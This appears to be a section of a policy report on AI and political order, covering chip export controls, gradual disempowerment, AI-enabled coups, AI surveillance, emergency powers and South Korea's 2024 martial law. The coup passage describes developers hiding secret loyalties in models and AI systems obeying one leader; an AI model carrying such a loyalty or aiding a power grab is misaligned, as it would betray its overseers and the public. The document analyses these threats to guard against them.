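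Chip controls could make war more or less likely, depending on which country is catching up with the other. If China were about to overtake the United States, slowing China down would reduce the American fear of decline and the temptation to act before it was too late. But Bessent says that the United States is ahead and that China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, the controls widen the gap and give China more reason to fear the future.

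Chip controls alone are unlikely to push China into a war. The American oil embargo helped push Japan into one in 1941, but Japan could not replace American oil and had perhaps two years' supply. China makes its own chips, though worse ones, and Bessent reports that it has ordered few of the second-tier American chips it can still buy under license. It also has nuclear weapons, which protect it from the worst a stronger rival could do. But the controls could add to the danger in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

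The controls would be more useful for peace if China could do something to have them relaxed. The United States could offer licenses for data centers that accept inspections, and tighten the rules again if inspectors found a violation. China would then get a reward for each step it took, and neither side would have to rely on the other's promises about the distant future. The arrangement would also put inspectors where the computing power is. American officials would have to accept that China would gain some capability, and Chinese officials would have to let foreigners into important facilities. Neither side will find this attractive while it expects to win the race.

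Trump and Xi could take an easier step in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the offices that will answer the incident channel at any hour and agree on three or four kinds of event that each side must report. They could also put the understanding on human control in writing, starting with nuclear weapons, on which both governments have already published the same position.

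## Keeping order without repression or a seizure of power

A country may have few riots because its people are content or because they can no longer resist, and an index of unrest would be equally low in both cases. If AI lets a government keep order without public support, the resulting stability could do more harm than the unrest it prevents.

### How a government could stop needing the public

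Rulers have always needed workers to tax, officials to apply the law, and soldiers and police to enforce it. Even a police state takes a lot of staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and some 180,000 informants, or one for every 60 inhabitants, and the regime still fell that autumn.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end this dependence bit by bit, without anyone planning it. Their argument about the state has four steps:

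1. AI produces most of the economy's output. Governments live on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to keep people educated and productive.
2. Machines take over much of the work of soldiers and police, so fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.
3. AI drafts and interprets the law, which becomes too complex for people to follow without AI's help.
4. Ignoring the public now costs the government little, and AI surveillance lets it stop protests before they begin.

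Such a country might look well run. Kulveit and colleagues expect less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections could continue, though politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass. Bostrom and colleagues list automated security among the causes of concentrated power, and add that it would give a regime finer control over how citizens behave. Dictatorships have often ended because the elite split or the public rebelled. If AI made both much less likely, a regime could become locked in.

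The best evidence for the first step comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public. Political scientists disagree about how much this weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions that exist before the money arrives may offer protection. But oil states still need human soldiers, so their history tests only part of the argument.

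The argument also implies that if most people live on income support, the government gains power over them while they lose influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would move the problem from the economy to the state without solving it. The danger is smaller if people have a legal right to the money under fixed rules, or own shares in their own names, than if a minister can stop the payments.

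### A faster route

A small group could also use AI to take power quickly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, starts from the fact that coups have needed many willing helpers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

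AI could replace a coup's human helpers in several ways. A head of state could insist on military systems that obey him personally. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in a model that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the coup, break into computer networks and design weapons.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, outside experts to test models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. Trained refusals would help stop a coup, as the Soviet commanders' refusals did in 1991, but only if the person giving the orders can't have the systems retrained.

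Soldiers do not always refuse to fire on civilians, as Chinese troops showed in Beijing in 1989. No one has yet carried out a coup with AI, and armies still need people to hold a capital city. The reason to act now is that governments will find it easier to set rules for automated forces before they own many of them.

### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely because people would notice it and resist. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as passive. He expects people whose living depends on AI companies to form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or autonomy to form another. Many in the second group would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to take different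 paths because their laws and institutions differ so much, which would make disempowerment neither uniform nor worldwide.

This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less convincing as reassurance. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who did resist, but troops and courts defeated both. He also concedes that China's government tightly controls public debate, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They would reply that people must resist before the state automates its security forces, because resistance may not work afterwards.

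Institutions do not always resist successfully either. According to Democracy Without Borders, the 2026 annual survey by V-Dem, a research institute that rates how democratic countries are, found 44 countries becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 are now autocracies. That ratio overstates the failure rate, because the list leaves out countries that stopped an earlier decline. It still shows that courts and parliaments often lose to leaders who lack advanced AI.

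In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments preoccupied with visible crises would neglect the slow loss of human control. That is a fair warning to anyone trying to avoid turbulence. The paper's estimate that this loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 35 years deserves little weight because it comes from a simulation, not observation of real institutions.

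Governments could at least watch for a gradual shift of power from humans to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI systems control, how complex legislation has become, and how large a part AI plays in courts and security forces. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions. They admit that such limits may not last, because a country that accepts them could fall behind rivals that don't.

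### What repression does to later unrest

Repression may not work even for a government that cares only about stopping protest. In a 2007 review, the political scientist Christian Davenport noted that studies had found almost every possible effect of repression on protest, including none.

Some of the disagreement comes from how long researchers wait before measuring. In Chile, María Angélica Bautista and colleagues compared counties near military bases that predated the 1973 coup with counties farther away. The army killed more people in the counties near bases, and those counties voted more heavily against Augusto Pinochet in the 1988 referendum that ended his rule. Fear had kept people there quiet for years without winning their support, and they voted against him at their first fairly safe chance.

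Repression can also backfire immediately. On November 30, 2013, riot police in Kyiv beat a few hundred protesters, many of them students. The next day hundreds of thousands marched, and within three months the president had fled. Evidence from war is also mixed. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín found that American bombing of South Vietnamese hamlets increased communist activity there, while Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling of Chechen villages reduced later attacks.

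AI surveillance probably reduces protest, which is worrying. The most relevant evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three co-authors. *AI-tocracy* found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. People are more likely to protest on fine days, but fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The places that bought more may also have spent more on ordinary policing, which could explain part of the difference.

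It may also avoid the backlash. People in Kyiv marched because they had seen the beatings. If software identifies the organizers and an official quietly warns them or blocks their train tickets, other people may see nothing. The streets would be quiet, but the government would no longer learn what people were angry about, making it harder to correct laws and benefits.

### Police monitoring of AI critics in Philadelphia

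Democracies, too, can start treating criticism as a danger. In December 2025, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center sent other police agencies a confidential bulletin about opposition to AI data centers. The center is a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, an office that shares intelligence among local, state and federal police. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a copy of the bulletin and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

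The bulletin warned that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centers in the region. Its examples included a social media user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, references to an anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*, and a Facebook meme. It acknowledged that the center had no specific information about any plan. It also counted "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution protects, as an indicator of risk.

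Police have good reason to look for threats, as the shots fired at the Indianapolis councillor's home a few months later showed. But angry posts are a very poor guide to who is dangerous. Violence is rare, so most people flagged would be harmless, just as most forecasts of rare political crises are false alarms. If 100,000 people in a region criticize data centers online and five of them would commit violence, a system that is 99 percent accurate would flag those five along with about 1,000 harmless critics. If police acted on the list, some critics would stop speaking out.

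The opposition in Philadelphia took an ordinary political course. Kariuki (2026), in *What's going on with AI data centers in Philly?*, reports that residents protested outside City Hall in September, and that the mayor has set up a task force to report on very large data centers by next June. This shows the kind of activity the bulletin had treated as a warning sign, though it doesn't prove that nobody was planning an attack.

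Such monitoring used to require officers to read the posts. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that hundreds of American police departments have centers that combine live camera feeds and other data, and that many now use AI software. Watford's *How 9/11 Changed the Way America Surveils Its Citizens* (2026) traces how surveillance became part of everyday policing in the 25 years after the attacks. As the cost of monitoring falls, police departments have less reason to limit it to real suspects.

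### When strong central action might be justified

Bostrom and colleagues also give the best argument for strong central power. It is based on conditional stabilization, their aim of having drastic measures ready in time to prevent a catastrophe. If AI let any small group make a deadly virus, acting only after a crime would be too late, and a government might have to monitor people closely enough to intercept an attack. They even consider favoring paths of AI development that give some actor a decisive advantage, so that it could stabilize the world if necessary.

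Whether emergency surveillance is worth the danger of dictatorship depends on how likely the catastrophe is without it. Suppose surveillance would cut the risk of catastrophe by 80 percent but has a 3 percent chance of turning into a permanent dictatorship, which would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The danger of dictatorship is then as bad as a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the original risk is 5 percent, surveillance removes 4 percentage points and is worth it. If the original risk is 1 percent, it removes only 0.8 points and does more harm than good. The break-even point is an original risk of about 1.9 percent.

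A leader who wants the powers therefore only has to persuade people that the risk is 5 percent when it is really 1 percent. So the evidence should come from people who gain nothing from the answer. At least two independent teams, one of them from another country, should confirm that the attack is feasible and that many people could carry it out. Officials should also have to show that a narrower measure would not be enough. International inspectors limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by tracking uranium and plutonium, without reading everyone's messages. Controls on advanced chips or on companies that make DNA to order could work similarly.

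Scientists can judge whether an attack is possible, but they have no mandate to decide how much freedom people should give up to prevent it. An elected legislature should make that decision, and courts should be able to enforce its limits. No equivalent exists for the whole world. The UN Security Council comes closest, but any of its five permanent members can block action, including action against itself. A state that used a lead in AI to impose order on everyone else would be judging its own case. This is a strong reason to negotiate joint controls before anyone has such a lead.

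### How governments have used emergency powers

Nine in ten constitutions let the government declare a state of emergency, which usually moves power to the executive and restricts some rights. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so because of Covid-19 in the spring of 2020. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil during an economic crisis. A sudden loss of jobs to AI could cause both political turmoil and an economic crisis.

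Most declarations of emergency are lawful. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

Lawful states of emergency can still damage democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 percent, so the estimate is sensitive to method. Both figures are relative, so if 4 percent of democracies declined in a normal year, a 75 percent increase would raise that share to 7 percent, and most would still come through unharmed. The crisis that prompted the emergency may also have caused some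 of the decline.

Hungary shows how an emergency can outlast its cause. On March 30, 2020, its parliament passed a law that let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date and allowed prison sentences of up to five years for some reporting on Covid-19, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* reports that Hungary has had one emergency after another since 2015, over migration, the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine. Its government often used the emergency powers for unrelated purposes. The institute chose five countries whose democracies had already declined, so its cases illustrate how governments abuse emergency powers but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

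An end date that the executive can extend alone is a weak limit. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a US Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that emergencies now end after a year unless the president renews them. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 declared between November 1979 and September 14, 2001. Presidents were still renewing nine of these in 2025 or 2026, the oldest of which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

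Most of these emergency declarations impose sanctions on foreigners and do little to restrict Americans, but the powers remain available. Presidents declared about seven new emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, and President Trump has declared them much faster since then, according to a New York Times analysis printed in The Spokesman-Review. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a law to end an emergency. The president can veto that law, so in practice ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of both houses.

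South Africa's constitution instead requires the government to get the National Assembly's approval to extend a state of emergency beyond 21 days. Each extension can last up to three months. The first needs a majority and later ones need 60 percent. During Covid-19, however, the government used an ordinary disaster law rather than declare a state of emergency. That law let a minister renew the restrictions every month, and they stayed in place for two years. Bjørnskov and colleagues similarly found that emergency declarations were more often unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Strict limits may tempt governments to go around them, so the same limits should apply to every law that grants comparable powers.

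Broad emergency powers, including the power to suspend rights, may not even save lives. In a comparison of up to 122 countries hit by natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, more people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, especially the power to suspend rights. The comparison adjusts for the number of people affected, but the countries may differ in other ways.

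### Six tests for measures taken in the name of order

These findings suggest six tests for any surveillance system, ban, deployment of troops or emergency law that a government defends as necessary for order:

- **A defined threat.** The government names a specific danger and the evidence for it. "Extremism" or "instability" is too vague, because nobody can show that it has ended.
- **An end date.** The measure stops after a few weeks unless the legislature votes to continue it, and each renewal needs a larger majority.
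- **Independent review.** A court or another body outside the executive can see the secret evidence and cancel the measure.
- **Protection of lawful protest.** Officials may not ban peaceful opposition or count it as evidence of danger.
- **Divided command of automated forces.** No one person can order machines to use force on the public or rewrite their instructions. Two officials who answer to different institutions must agree, and a third keeps the records.
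- **A way to remove those in charge.** The measure cannot suspend elections, the legislature or the courts.

The last test matters most, because leaders whom nobody can remove can ignore the other five. The tests need not delay a response to a real attack, since a government could act at once and face review within days. A permanent danger is harder to deal with. If the means to make a deadly virus were permanently within anyone's reach, controls with a fixed end date would be reckless. Legislators could still vote regularly on whether to renew the controls, but they would face strong pressure to approve every renewal.

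### The tests applied to South Korea

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in South Korea. He accused the opposition of paralyzing the government and spoke of "anti-state forces". He sent soldiers to the National Assembly and the election commission.

| Test | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defined threat | Yoon pointed to no war or armed uprising | Failed |
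| End date | The declaration had none | Failed |
| Independent review | The constitution let a majority of the Assembly end martial law, but the army's decree banned the Assembly from meeting | Passed in law, nearly failed in practice |
| Lawful protest | The decree banned all political activity | Failed |
| Divided command | Orders ran from the president through commanders he had chosen | Failed |
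| Removal | The Assembly impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025 | Passed |

South Korea's martial law failed most of the tests, and it lasted about six hours. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes its quick end to a large and rapid public response, the efforts of parliamentary staff, and hesitation among the security forces. Staff blocked corridors with furniture while legislators climbed the fence. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 legislators had reached the chamber, and all 190 voted to end martial law.

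Ending martial law required 151 votes, so soldiers could have prevented it by keeping out 40 of the members who voted, but many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Armed drones and robots under the president's sole command would probably have closed the gates within minutes, and the constitutional rule that ended martial law would have been useless.

South Korea could protect that rule by letting members vote remotely when someone blocks the building, and by requiring the speaker's consent before any automated system operates on Assembly grounds. Other democracies depend on the same human hesitation, and most have not decided what will replace it once machines guard their parliaments.
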